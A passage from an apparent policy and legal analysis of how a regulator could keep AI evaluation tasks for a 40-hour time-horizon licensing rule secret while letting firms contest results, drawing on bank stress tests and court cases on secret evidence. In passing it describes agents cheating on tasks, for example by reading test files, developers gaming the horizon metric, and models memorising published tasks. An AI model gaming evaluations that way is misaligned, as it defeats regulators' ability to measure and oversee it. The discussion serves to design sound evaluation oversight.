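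The senators also complained that the Fed was weakening the models while publishing them. They cited Barr's calculation that the new versions would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests. A regulator could publish a model without weakening it, but a comment process gives regulated firms a regular opportunity to ask for weaker models.

On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted that year's scenarios largely as proposed. It kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first use public comments to improve the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening because the Fed was freezing the buffers at outdated levels. The 2026 test, held in June, did not change any bank's buffer.

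Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman credited the comments with two new provisions in the final framework. The Board adopted the framework on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. It will now ask for comments on scenarios and material model changes every year, and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, that the averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level.

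Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should instead stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The equivalent for AI would be a secret test that prompts a closer inspection but doesn't trigger a licensing duty by itself. The firm would then have a much weaker case for seeing the tasks.

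### Optimising against a model and memorising a task

The comparison with AI holds best for the method. The Fed feared that banks would use its method to improve their results, and a firm that knows the formula for a time horizon can likewise improve its result without making its agent less capable. METR's recalculation for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that passing more of the easiest tasks can cut a horizon by a quarter. The same proportional drop would bring an agent's horizon from 52 hours to 39, so a developer could avoid needing a licence by improving the agent's performance on very short tasks, even though it remained just as good at long ones. METR's formula is already public, so secrecy can't prevent this, but the regulator could choose a curve on which easy tasks have less influence.

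Tasks differ from the Fed's models. To exploit a published model, a bank has to buy or sell real assets, which costs money and leaves a record that examiners can inspect. An AI model can memorise a published task with almost no effort, and the regulator may see no sign of it. The Fed can also reuse a published model the next year, because it applies the model to new bank assets and a new scenario, but a memorised task is no use for a second test.

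Even the Fed's scenarios, which Barr likened to exam questions, are safer to release than AI tasks. The 2025 proposal moved the date of the Fed's snapshot of banks' assets from 31 December to 30 September. If the Fed publishes draft scenarios in October, as it did in 2025, banks can no longer rearrange the assets in that year's snapshot. An AI regulator could likewise fix the version of a model before releasing the tasks, but the developer would still have them when it trained the next version.

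The Fed's experience also shows how slow consultation can be. The Fed took a little over 11 months to get from the October proposal to final rules, and it left the buffers unchanged in the meantime. At their recent pace, AI agents' horizons would grow more than eightfold in that time. A regulator that invited comments on every change to its method could still be discussing how to measure 40-hour agents when developers were selling 300-hour ones. It would do better to publish the package with each result, correct proven mistakes at once, and keep lengthy consultation for changes to the rule itself.

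## Sealed review by the firm's outside experts

A firm might be able to use the published code and results to show that its 41-hour measurement depends on two long tasks, but not to show that either task is faulty. In a sealed review, the firm hires outside experts, who read those tasks and the transcripts and promise not to share the contents with the firm. This lets the firm choose who checks the tasks for faults, while the regulator keeps them from the people who train the models. American labour lawyers argued over almost the same arrangement in the 1970s, in a dispute about a test for power plant technicians.

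### The aptitude test at Detroit Edison

Detroit Edison, a Michigan utility, used aptitude tests to choose workers for Instrument Man B, a job repairing and adjusting a power plant's instruments. In 1971 ten employees at its Monroe plant applied for six openings. None passed, and the company gave the jobs to people from outside their bargaining unit. Under the union's contract, seniority decided promotions unless the candidates' abilities differed significantly. The union took the case to arbitration and asked to see the test.

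The company supplied its studies of how well the test predicted performance, an outside consultant's report, the raw scores without names, and sample questions. It withheld the test, the answer sheets and the named scores. Later it offered to show the test and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the union objected to having to "employ an outsider" for ordinary grievance work. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining, ordered the company to give the test directly to the union but barred the union from copying it or revealing the questions to employees.

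In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), five of the nine justices rejected that order. The test worked only if applicants had not seen the questions, and there were few ways to enforce the restrictions on the union. The union had not been a party when the appeals court enforced the Board's order, so it was doubtful that a court could hold it in contempt. In any case, neither contempt nor a labour complaint would hold the union responsible for an accidental leak, which was the most realistic danger.

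In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the company's lawyer, John McGuinn, pointed out that the union officials who would read the test were also employees who might take it one day. This concern applies even more strongly to AI, because a developer's engineers would be reading the tasks while they built the next model to be tested on them. McGuinn admitted that trusting a psychologist was also "a very large risk", but he relied on the profession's duty to keep tests secret. AI evaluators have no comparable professional body to discipline them, so a regulator would have to set duties and penalties for them.

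Justice White, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the majority exaggerated the danger. He reasoned that the union had represented the company's employees since about 1943 and would not want to damage that relationship, and that a leak would anger members who could pass the test fairly. He also objected to the psychologist, because Congress had made the union the employees' representative and the company's plan would make an outsider "a partner, if not primary actor" in their grievances. The fee might also discourage the union from asking for the test at all.

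White's argument about trust is weaker for an AI developer. A developer will also deal with its regulator for years, but it could gain far more from a leak, because it could use the tasks to influence its next result. His complaint about the outsider applies better, because the firm's managers would have to decide whether to contest a result on the advice of experts who couldn't show them the evidence.

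The case is only a partial precedent for the 40-hour rule. The Court was interpreting a labour statute, not the constitutional right to due process, and it did not hold that a psychologist's review would always be enough. Five weeks later, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* (1979), the Sixth Circuit simply refused to enforce direct delivery to the union. But the government had used sealed review for its own tests. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Civil Service Commission had won protective orders allowing only lawyers and professional psychologists to see its tests.

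The arbitrator in the original dispute thought the union's lack of access to the test had not hurt its case. Using the company's own statistics, he decided that the pass mark was too high and ordered the company to reconsider three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, one of whom won promotion. The main question about that test was whether high scorers did the job well, which he could judge from statistics. But a table of results can't show that an AI task's scoring program accepts unfinished work, so an expert reader would add more under the 40-hour rule than at Detroit Edison.

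### The EU's rules on access

The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, in force since August, sets out a detailed form of sealed review. It applies when the Commission is considering a fine against a provider of a general-purpose AI model, but a legislature could borrow it for a licensing rule.

The provider gets access to the file only after the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings, so its experts can't use the file to object to the harness or the token budget before the test. Under Article 8(3), a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts then get access to the unredacted file. The provider engages them, but they may not be its employees, and it must give the Commission their names in advance. They may not share the documents or their content with anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, and they may use what they learn only in that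 case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission decides how long they have access and whether they read the documents electronically or at its premises.

An expert may be a former or future employee of the provider. If an expert joins the provider or another firm in the same markets during the investigation or within three years of its end, both the expert and the provider that engaged them must promptly tell the Commission the terms of the job. The expert must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents and will keep their content confidential. Three years is a long time in this field, since time horizons would grow about a thousandfold at their recent pace and the regulator would have replaced its suite long before then. The weakness is that the expert only has to report the new job, so someone could read the tasks and be designing the provider's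 training data two months later.

Article 3 is stricter for experts who run evaluations on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts they had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. They must stay independent throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss them if their security lapses. It's reasonable to ask for less neutrality from a firm's own expert, whose job is to help the firm make its case. But the risk of a leak depends on where the expert works next, whichever side hired them.

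The deadline for written observations suits legal argument better than testing. The provider has at least 21 days to submit up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Fifty pages is enough for a refitted curve and criticism of a few tasks. But in 21 days, an expert working 40-hour weeks has only 120 hours, too few to attempt a single 160-hour task, let alone check its rating. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons, but a provider that can't sell its model because of an interim order under Article 5(3) may not want the delay.

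The experts have one week after gaining access to ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version of a document to the provider, or to admit more experts. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where this is indispensable to the provider's right to be heard. A week is too short to search a large suite of tasks for faults. Publishing the task-level results beforehand would let the experts start with the few tasks that could change the outcome.

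The Commission may limit even this access by providing redacted documents instead, to avoid disproportionate delay or work. Under Article 8(4), it may also withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if the likely harm to the party that submitted it outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

### Whether the Commission's tasks are internal documents

Article 8(5) might prevent the experts from seeing the tasks. It excludes from access the "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission and other public bodies. A task that the Commission wrote for its own use and never shared with outsiders seems to fit that description.

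Other provisions support disclosing the test tasks. Under Article 8(2) the provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with redactions for business secrets and other confidential information. A finding that a model has a horizon of 41 hours would almost certainly mention the test. Article 8(3) gives the experts all documents on the file, and it makes an express exception for Article 8(4) but not for Article 8(5). A provider could argue that Article 8(5) protects only the Commission's deliberations, such as drafts and exchanges between officials, and not a task used to produce the evidence.

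The Commission could reply that its findings need mention only the evaluation report, not each task, and that a non-confidential version of a secret task might be little more than a code number. Also, if Article 8(5) covered only deliberations, the words "confidential information" would add very little to it. The paragraph lets the Commission disclose whatever is necessary to prove an infringement, but it seems to leave the choice to the Commission.

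Article 8(4) doesn't resolve the question, because it weighs only the provider's need for a document against the harm to whoever submitted it. If the Commission wrote the tasks itself, nobody submitted them, and the public's loss of a working test doesn't count. The drafters may have assumed that Article 8(5) covered test tasks, or may not have thought about them. A contractor that supplied tasks would more easily qualify as a submitting party, so the answer could depend on who wrote them. Such a contractor should read Article 9(2) before delivering anything, because a person who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to them.

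Both readings are defensible. The provider's reading is stronger for transcripts than for tasks, because its own model wrote much of the transcripts' text. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that nobody outside the Commission could ever examine decisive evidence, but it might choose a safeguard other than Article 8(3). A legislature could avoid the dispute by stating in the 40-hour rule that the firm's experts may see the tasks, scoring programs, timing records and transcripts.

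### Protective orders for source code

American courts regularly let experts read a company's secret source code under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, a 2021 decision by the New Jersey Appellate Division in a murder case, concerned TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixture of DNA. The program's results linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. He asked for the source code, and its developer, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection on terms that his expert thought unworkable.

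| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Pickett's proposed order | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Defence expert with no interest in competing software | Experts with no commercial or employment interest in competing software, and others who accept the order | Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
| Where | Place chosen by the company, under supervision and video recording | Stand-alone computer | Electronically or at the Commission's premises |
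| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered afterwards | Notes, software tools and screenshots for the report | Left to the Commission's terms |
| Penalty for a leak | Automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach | None specified |

Cybergenetics later let the expert keep the notes but still insisted on pen and paper. Its founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading the 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The judges took this as evidence that a purely visual inspection would be useless. They required disclosure under a protective order and left the details to the trial judge. A defendant has to show a particular need for the material, and one of the factors is how well a protective order could protect the company's secrets.

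The judges cited patent litigation, where competitors routinely have to disclose code to each other's experts, to show that companies can manage with less protection. The model order used by the federal court in northern California lets experts print portions of the code for analysis, gives certain other people access, and does not provide for financial liability. Patent courts can also impose a prosecution bar, which stops people who have seen a rival's secret technology from drafting patent applications in the same field for a set period. A bar like this fits the AI problem better than a promise of silence because it restricts the work in which an expert might use the knowledge, even unconsciously.

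The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) took a much narrower view of disclosure for the same program, TrueAllele. It held that federal evidence rules did not require the government to disclose the source code, because the defence could test the program without it. Prosecutors had offered Anderson's lawyers a computer running TrueAllele, along with the DNA profiles in the case and about 27,000 others. The developer had also run the evidence through five unaffiliated programs, with similar results.

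A regulator could cite *Anderson* to argue that a firm with the published harness and code has enough to test the method. But the firm can run them only on its own tasks, whereas Anderson's lawyers could run the program that produced the evidence. *Pickett* is also closer to the 40-hour rule because TrueAllele's output, like a time horizon, has no true value to compare it with, unlike a breath test, which can be checked against a blood sample. The New Jersey judges gave special weight to reading the code for this reason.

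The two cases suggest that experts should be able to run the secret material as well as read it. In a sealed review, an expert could write a deliberately unfinished solution and submit it to the scoring program. If it passed, the expert would have proved that the program accepts unfinished work, without timing anyone. Human times are harder to check, but METR records the screens of the people it times. If a regulator did the same, an expert might find from the recordings that someone spent 30 of 160 hours waiting for a slow download.

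### The room

The regulator has to give the experts somewhere to work. A reading room with paper copies is the most secure option, but experts couldn't run the scoring program there. They could run the task in a secure computing environment, a machine or isolated network that the regulator controls and from which nobody can copy files, while the regulator logged what they opened. Experts could use this environment remotely, but they could then get around the ban on copying by filming the screen, so they should probably review the longest tasks on the regulator's premises.

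The Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) describes a review that went wrong, involving a rival DNA program called STRmix. A defence expert, Nathan Adams, had three days in November 2022 to review the code of one version. He could not get the program to run, partly because he lacked a licence file. He maintained that he had told the developer's local lawyers, but according to documents attributed to those lawyers, he had not made the requests he claimed. Neither the court nor the program's lead witness heard of the trouble at the time. Adams submitted his report eight months later, and the judge gave his opinions minimal weight.

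Another expert, Paul Martin, had problems with a later version and got help from the developer when he asked. He found the code professional and well written, though he had only skimmed most of it. He would have liked to test it running, but the defence had not hired him to do so. The judge gave his opinions significant weight but noted that they were mostly superficial.

A regulator could avoid much of this by having its own staff do a trial run on the machine before the experts arrive. The time limit should start only when the experts confirm that the tasks work. The regulator should also keep a written record of all requests for help, so that nobody has to reconstruct them at trial.

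The reviewers also need an AI model in the room. OpenAI used AI agents as well as engineers when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, and reviewers with a few weeks to read thousands of pages of transcripts would want the same help. Pasting a task into a commercial chatbot would send it to a developer's servers, possibly those of the firm contesting the result. The regulator could instead install an open-weight model on the isolated machine. It would be some months behind the best commercial models, but still useful for searching transcripts.

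### What the experts may tell the firm

The EU regulation forbids experts to disclose the documents "or their content". Read strictly, this might bar them even from saying that one long task is faulty. The terms of disclosure should specify what the experts may include in an open report to the firm. A full version would go only to the regulator and any court.

A short entry for each task, giving its code number, the type of fault, the runs affected and the corrected horizon, would be enough. The toy suite gives an example, with the agent's 12 long passes all coming from two tasks. If the experts find that the scoring program for one of the two accepts unfinished work, six passes become failures and the horizon drops from 40 hours to about 29. The firm can check that calculation with the published code without learning what the task was.

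The regulator should then be able to ask for a review of tasks that the agent failed. If only the firm chooses which tasks to examine, the review will find only errors whose correction helps the firm. If the review finds another 160-hour task whose scoring rejected correct work in all six runs, the number of passes on long tasks goes back up to 12 and the horizon returns to 40 hours.

Somebody has to check the open report for secrets before it is released. If the regulator's staff do this alone, they can delete criticism as well as secrets. A better arrangement would let them object to particular words within a few days and send any disagreement to a neutral official. The risk usually comes from explaining a flaw in detail. Saying that "the scoring program accepts unfinished work" reveals little, but describing the missing step could tell a developer how to pass.

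The experts may also need help from the firm's engineers. Suppose a transcript shows the agent opening an odd file just before it passes a task. An engineer might recognise this as a trick the model learned in training, but the experts can't show the transcript to anyone at the firm. In *Pickett*, Adams raised a similar objection to a ban on email, because he would have needed to consult specialists in biology and statistics.

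Confidentiality restricts only what the experts can disclose from the review, so the engineers can tell them everything they know before it starts, including every way they have seen the model cheat. During the review, the experts could send the engineers general questions that the regulator had approved, such as whether the model tends to look for test files. Specialists from outside the firm could sign the same terms and see the task. Most complaints about the harness or the model version don't involve secret material, so the engineers can investigate those directly.

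### Memory and the shortage of experts

An honest expert can return every document and still remember that the suite tests, say, the repair of a damaged database. Months later, that expert might recommend more database training without thinking of it as a leak. A rule like the prosecution bar would keep experts from helping any developer choose training data or prepare for the regulator's test while the tasks they read were still in use. If the regulator replaced its long tasks every year, the bar could be short. Each expert should also see only the tasks in dispute, which in the toy example are two or three of the 20.

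The bar would deter some of the best-qualified reviewers. Few people can judge whether a week-long machine learning task has a fair scoring rule, and developers are their obvious employers. Other kinds of task need less specialised reviewers. An experienced programmer from a bank could check a task about testing trading strategies. Martin's evidence carried weight even though he had no background in DNA analysis. Firms could compensate experts in AI research for the work they have to turn down, though large payments would make the experts look less independent.

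The DNA cases also suggest that when the same few experts appear repeatedly, confidentiality terms from one case can limit what they say in the next. Adams had reviewed STRmix before, but testified that earlier confidentiality agreements prevented him from using what he had found. The judge counted his hints about undisclosed flaws against him. In *Anderson*, a defence expert had already read TrueAllele's code under a protective order in another case. The appeals court noted that he had identified no specific errors from that review, and that Anderson had not asked for relief from the order.

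The same thing could happen under the 40-hour rule if an expert found a broken task for one firm and could not disclose it when advising the next. The EU regulation allows such information to be used in "related" proceedings, but two firms' separate contests over the same suite may not qualify. The regulator should have to correct a proven fault in every result that used the task, so that rivals benefit without hiring the same expert.

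### The penalty for a leak

The EU regulation specifies no penalty for a leak by the firm's experts, so a legislature that copied it would have to add one. A court can punish a leak as contempt only if it has issued an order that binds the experts, which was the difficulty with the union at Detroit Edison. Both the experts and the firm should therefore accept the order in writing before anyone opens a task. Deliberate disclosure could carry criminal penalties and a ban from future reviews.

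Carelessness is harder to deal with. In *Pickett*, the prosecution wanted the $1 million to be owed even for negligent handling, backed by $3 million of insurance. The judges knew of no order that rigid, and Adams doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability. Those objections are weaker when the client is a large AI developer, which could insure its experts and agree to pay for replacing any task they leaked. The firm's liability should depend on what the leak exposed, because $1 million would cover the timing of only about 15 tasks of 160 hours each, at the $64,000 estimated earlier for timing four people on one such task.

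The regulator can penalize a leak only if it knows who leaked. It could vary harmless details between the experts' copies, such as file names or the numbers in a sample dataset, and look for those details in a new model's answers. This would catch verbatim copying, but not an expert who remembered the idea of the task and passed it on.

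## Private examination of the tasks by a judge

A regulator that doesn't trust the firm's experts with a task can show it to a judge instead. This private examination of evidence by a judge, called in camera review, takes two forms. In a sealed hearing, the firm's outside lawyers also read the tasks and argue about them, under an order not to disclose the contents, while the public and the firm's staff are excluded. In ex parte review, the judge reads the tasks without anyone from the firm's side. A sealed hearing is much like the sealed review by outside experts, except that it takes place in court, so the harder questions concern ex parte review.

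Judges routinely read a secret document to decide whether the other side should see it, but they much more rarely rely on one to decide who wins. In *Abourezk v. Reagan* (1986), a dispute about visas, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, wrote that courts may not normally decide a case on evidence that only one side has seen. A judge who reads a disputed task alone, finds it sound and upholds a 41-hour result would be deciding the case on such evidence.

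### What the regulator lodges and what the firm receives

The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British court that hears appeals involving national security, has some of the most detailed rules. *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets them out. The government must file the evidence it relies on and any material it knows of that helps the other side. It must also explain why it objects to disclosure and, where it safely can, supply a version that the other side may read. If it blacks out part of the secret material, the judges normally still receive a complete copy.

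Under the 40-hour rule, the regulator would give the judge each disputed task's instructions, files and scoring program, along with the timing records, the transcripts and the reviewers' notes. The duty to file material that helps the developer might matter most, because a judge working alone would not know to ask for, say, a staff member's note that a task was ambiguous.

When SIAC rejects an objection to disclosure, the government can still keep the material secret, but SIAC can stop it from relying on that material. A regulator that lost such a ruling and still wanted to keep a task secret would probably withdraw the task and refit the curve. In the toy suite where two tasks account for all 12 of the agent's passes on long tasks, withdrawing one of those two tasks lowers the horizon from 40 hours to about 30, while withdrawing a long task that the agent always failed raises it to about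 43. The judge should therefore allow the regulator to withdraw only tasks the firm has challenged. Otherwise, the regulator could choose withdrawals that move the horizon in the direction it wants.

SIAC gives both sides an open judgment. If that omits some of the reasons, the government's lawyers and the special advocates, who represent the excluded person's interests, also receive a closed judgment. An appeal court can read both. In ZZ's case, the Court of Appeal found that the two judgments together gave sufficient reasons, although SIAC's open judgment had admitted that "little of the case against" him had been disclosed. An AI firm in the same position would have to write its grounds of appeal without knowing why it had lost.

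### Two pilots and a video app

The regulator's best American precedent concerns two Saudi pilots, Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie, who held American pilots' certificates and used them to fly abroad. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration revoked the certificates because the Transportation Security Administration had classed both men as security threats. The pilots received the documents the agency was willing to release, but the facts behind the decision were in classified intelligence reports. They replied that they couldn't rebut allegations they hadn't seen.

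Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Rogers (2004) upheld the revocations in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The judges read the intelligence reports ex parte, without the pilots or their lawyers, and found substantial evidence for the decision, meaning evidence a reasonable person might accept as proof. Rogers did not decide whether the pilots, as foreigners living abroad, had any constitutional rights. She held that even if they did, they had received enough process, because they could reply in writing, a senior official had reviewed the whole record again from the start, and the court had read it in private. Applying the *Mathews* factors, she wrote that the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft outside the United States "pales in significance" beside the need to keep terrorists from using planes as weapons.

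*Jifry* allows an agency to take away a licence on evidence the holder never sees, but an AI developer could distinguish the case. An American firm with a product on sale has clear constitutional rights and more at stake in the country than the licence holders in *Jifry* had. The evidence would also be harder for a judge to review. Rogers described the record in *Jifry* as "not lengthy" and the basis for the agency's conclusion as "obvious". A judge can read an intelligence report in an afternoon, but a suite of 228 tasks with six runs each produces well over a thousand transcripts.

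Congress has also provided for ex parte review by statute. Under the U.S. Code, administrative law judges must examine classified evidence ex parte in hearings on pilots' certificates, and a case on FindLaw quotes a similar provision for designating terrorist organisations. Both provisions cover classified information, so a legislature that wanted the same procedure for unclassified test tasks would have to write its own provision.

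The TikTok litigation shows how courts can avoid the problem. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose the American services that distribute and host it. When TikTok sued, the government blacked out parts of its brief and evidence and gave complete versions only to the judges. TikTok objected and, as an alternative, asked for a temporary injunction and a special master, an outsider appointed to assist the court. *The D.C. Circuit Court's TikTok Ban Decision, Explained* (Vattikonda and Kelley, 2025) quotes TikTok's argument that a special master "could mitigate the prejudice" of the secret filings.

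The D.C. Circuit (2024) let the government file the classified material but upheld the law using only the public filings. It dismissed the request for a special master as moot, so it never decided whether one would have helped. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) also relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this. He wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns", quoted *Greene*, and suggested that Congress or the committee on court rules might look for a fair way to handle it.

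Neither court ruled on whether it could have used the secret filings. A judge in a licensing case could also avoid the question by recalculating the horizon without the disputed tasks. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on the toy suite's 10-hour tasks and 24 of 60 on its 160-hour tasks, for a horizon of 85 hours. The firm disputes two of the 160-hour tasks, which the agent passed on every run. Without them, the agent has 12 passes in 48 runs on 160-hour tasks and a horizon of about 47 hours. Both horizons are above the limit, so the firm needs a licence either way, and the judge can rule from the public table without examining any tasks. This won't work if the agent's horizon is 41 hours, because removing almost any 160-hour task that it passed would bring the horizon below the limit.

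### The essence of the case

When a judge has to rely on secret evidence, European law requires the person affected to know at least the essence of the case against them. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years when the government refused to let him back in on public security grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that he must always learn the essence of those grounds. The authorities could withhold the supporting evidence where strictly necessary, but they had to prove that disclosure would harm state security. The national court also had to consider whether secrecy made the evidence less convincing.

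WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that the English Court of Appeal then applied this as a minimum requirement that the need to protect confidential evidence could not override. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* describes the judgment as setting high minimum standards for deportation cases. The judgment's reasoning could also apply outside deportation cases, because it rests on Article 47 of the Charter, which protects anyone enforcing rights under EU law.

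The regulator would argue that the 41-hour figure is the essence of its case and that the tasks are only evidence. On that view, publishing the code and the task-level results already gives the firm more than *ZZ* requires. The firm could reply that a bare figure is as hard to answer as Jifry's notice, which stated only that he posed a security threat.

The firm has the better argument when the dispute is about particular tasks. A useful summary would identify each task by its code number and state the general kind of work involved, what the scoring program checks, and why the reviewers accepted any suspicious run as honest. It might say that a task involves repairing damaged software, that the program tests the repaired software but not how the agent fixed it, and that reviewers cleared a run in which the agent had opened a test file. The firm could then argue whether opening that file was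 cheating.

Someone also has to check that the summary is true, as the Austrian case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, BAILII) shows. A phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, said that trade secrets prevented it from explaining further. What it had already told her indicated very good credit, which the Viennese court saw as a sign that the information didn't match the real assessment.

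The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general exclusion on access to trade secrets. The Court also held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, because the person must be able to understand which data counted and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

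An AI firm couldn't rely on this ruling directly, since the ruling interprets a data protection law that protects people, not companies. But it shows that European courts accept private review of a commercial secret to decide what to release. If they extended the reasoning, a statute that barred judges from ever releasing a task would be vulnerable.

### Special advocates

Britain tries to make closed hearings less one-sided by appointing special advocates, security-cleared barristers who are not responsible to the person whose interests they represent. In the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), the government can't rely on secret material unless a special advocate is appointed. The advocate can argue for more disclosure, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence.

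The main limit on special advocates is that they need SIAC's permission to discuss the case once they have received the secret material. Until then, they may talk freely to the person they represent. The government sees any request for permission and can object to it. The person's lawyers can still write to the advocate, who may reply only to confirm that the letter has arrived.

In a licensing case, the firm's engineers could brief the advocate before the advocate saw the secret material. Afterwards, as in a sealed review, the advocate would need permission to ask them about a puzzling transcript, and the regulator would learn from the request which run looked doubtful. The advocate would also need a programmer working under the same restrictions, because a barrister can't test a scoring program.

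The system also depends on the government's support. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that 33 special advocates made a joint submission that year on the difficulties of these procedures to an official review by Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that 25 of them, most of those in practice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, then refused new appointments. They complained that the government had failed to support the system and had not responded to Ouseley's recommendations of November 2022. When the government did respond, it defended the closed procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

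A more serious breakdown came on 20 January 2026, when Government Legal Department staff entered a special advocate's office and took sensitive and legally privileged documents from her safe, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*. Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office* explains that she had represented one Guantanamo detainee's interests before taking on another's case, and had successfully used material from a separate case in closed hearings for the new one. Mr Justice Chamberlain wrote in *Al-Libi v Home Office* (2026) that the incident had caused significant concern among special advocates generally.

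According to Matrix Chambers, Chamberlain held that the ordinary court rules on disclosure apply to special advocates. Those rules normally restrict the use of disclosed documents to the case in which they were disclosed. An advocate who learned of a broken task while acting for one AI developer might therefore need a judge's permission to mention it when acting for another.

Appointments can also be slow. In The National Archives' *Witness IIA126, R (on the Application of) v The Chairman*, a case about the public inquiry into British operations in Afghanistan, the judge called the process "unavoidably lengthy". The special advocates received the secret material in mid-January 2026, about four months after the claimant asked for documents. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by keeping a list of cleared advocates and programmers.

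### Finding a fault in a week-long task

A judge is well placed to decide some disputes about a task. Judges routinely compare conduct with rules, and deciding whether an agent cheated often means comparing what it did with what the instructions allowed. If the instructions forbid reading the test files and the transcript shows that the agent read them, the judge needs little technical help. A judge can also check whether the regulator followed its published procedure and whether the people it timed had the required experience.

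A faulty scoring program is much harder to find. A judge might notice that the tests demand a function name missing from the instructions, but only if someone pointed to the line. Nobody could expect a judge to notice that a program accepts a database repair that loses one record in a thousand. Specialists also struggle, as the disagreement between OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro showed. A judge who hears only from the regulator's staff will probably find only the faults the staff already know about.

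American federal courts can bring in help of three kinds:

| Helper | Role | Firm's chance to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | Reports findings as evidence | Receives the findings and can question the expert under oath |
| Technical adviser | Explains the subject to the judge in private | Usually none, since the advice isn't evidence |
| Special master | Holds hearings and recommends findings | Can object before the judge adopts them |

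A technical adviser would be the easiest to combine with ex parte review but would leave the firm worst off. The adviser could persuade the judge that a task was sound, and the firm would have no chance to show that the advice was wrong. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), an appeals court let a trial judge consult an economist as a technical adviser on a damages calculation, but the parties had seen the underlying evidence.

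A court-appointed expert would be better. The expert could run the same checks that the firm's own experts would run in a sealed review, but would report to the court. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a full attempt at a 160-hour task would cost about $16,000, but checking the scoring program should take far less time. The firm should be able to propose tests before the expert starts, because *Mantovanelli* suggests that criticism after the report may come too late.

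In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Viennese court had appointed an expert to determine what the credit agency had to disclose. According to the judgment on BAILII, the expert's list included the data used, the formula and the value assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to release scores calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after, so that the woman could check the explanation against them. A court's expert in an AI case could recommend which facts about a task would let the firm test the regulator's account, and the judge could decide which were safe to release.

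American courts reviewing an agency's decision usually consider only the record the agency had. In *Jifry*, the judges refused to consider information that the pilots submitted after the argument. A fault that the court's expert finds in a task might also be outside the record. The licensing statute should let the judge either consider the fault anyway or send the case back for the regulator to rescore the task.

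### How far a judge would defer

Even a judge who understood the task would not measure the horizon again. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. Courts also defer heavily on security. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit reviewed a woman's placement on the No Fly List and described its review of the facts as "highly deferential," citing courts' limited competence in national security.

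A regulator would probably win an argument about which of two reasonable curves to fit, provided it explained its choice. A court would have less reason to defer to it on whether a scoring program accepts unfinished work, because an expert can settle that by testing the program. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have decided for themselves what ambiguous statutes mean, so a judge could decide without deferring to the regulator whether "40 hours" refers to the central estimate or the lower end of the interval.

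Combining deference with secrecy is risky for the firm. Judges can defer to an agency in an ordinary scientific dispute partly because the agency's critics have read the evidence and had a chance to expose mistakes. In ex parte review, the judge defers to the agency just as much without hearing from those critics.

European courts have partly recognised this problem. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The European Commission refused after consulting a group of experts, but the Court of Justice annulled the decision because the experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge and the university had no chance to put its case. The Court reasoned that fair procedure matters more when an authority has wide technical discretion. An AI firm could use the same argument against a regulator that asks a court to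 defer to its technical judgment and to keep its test tasks secret.

### Test security and national security

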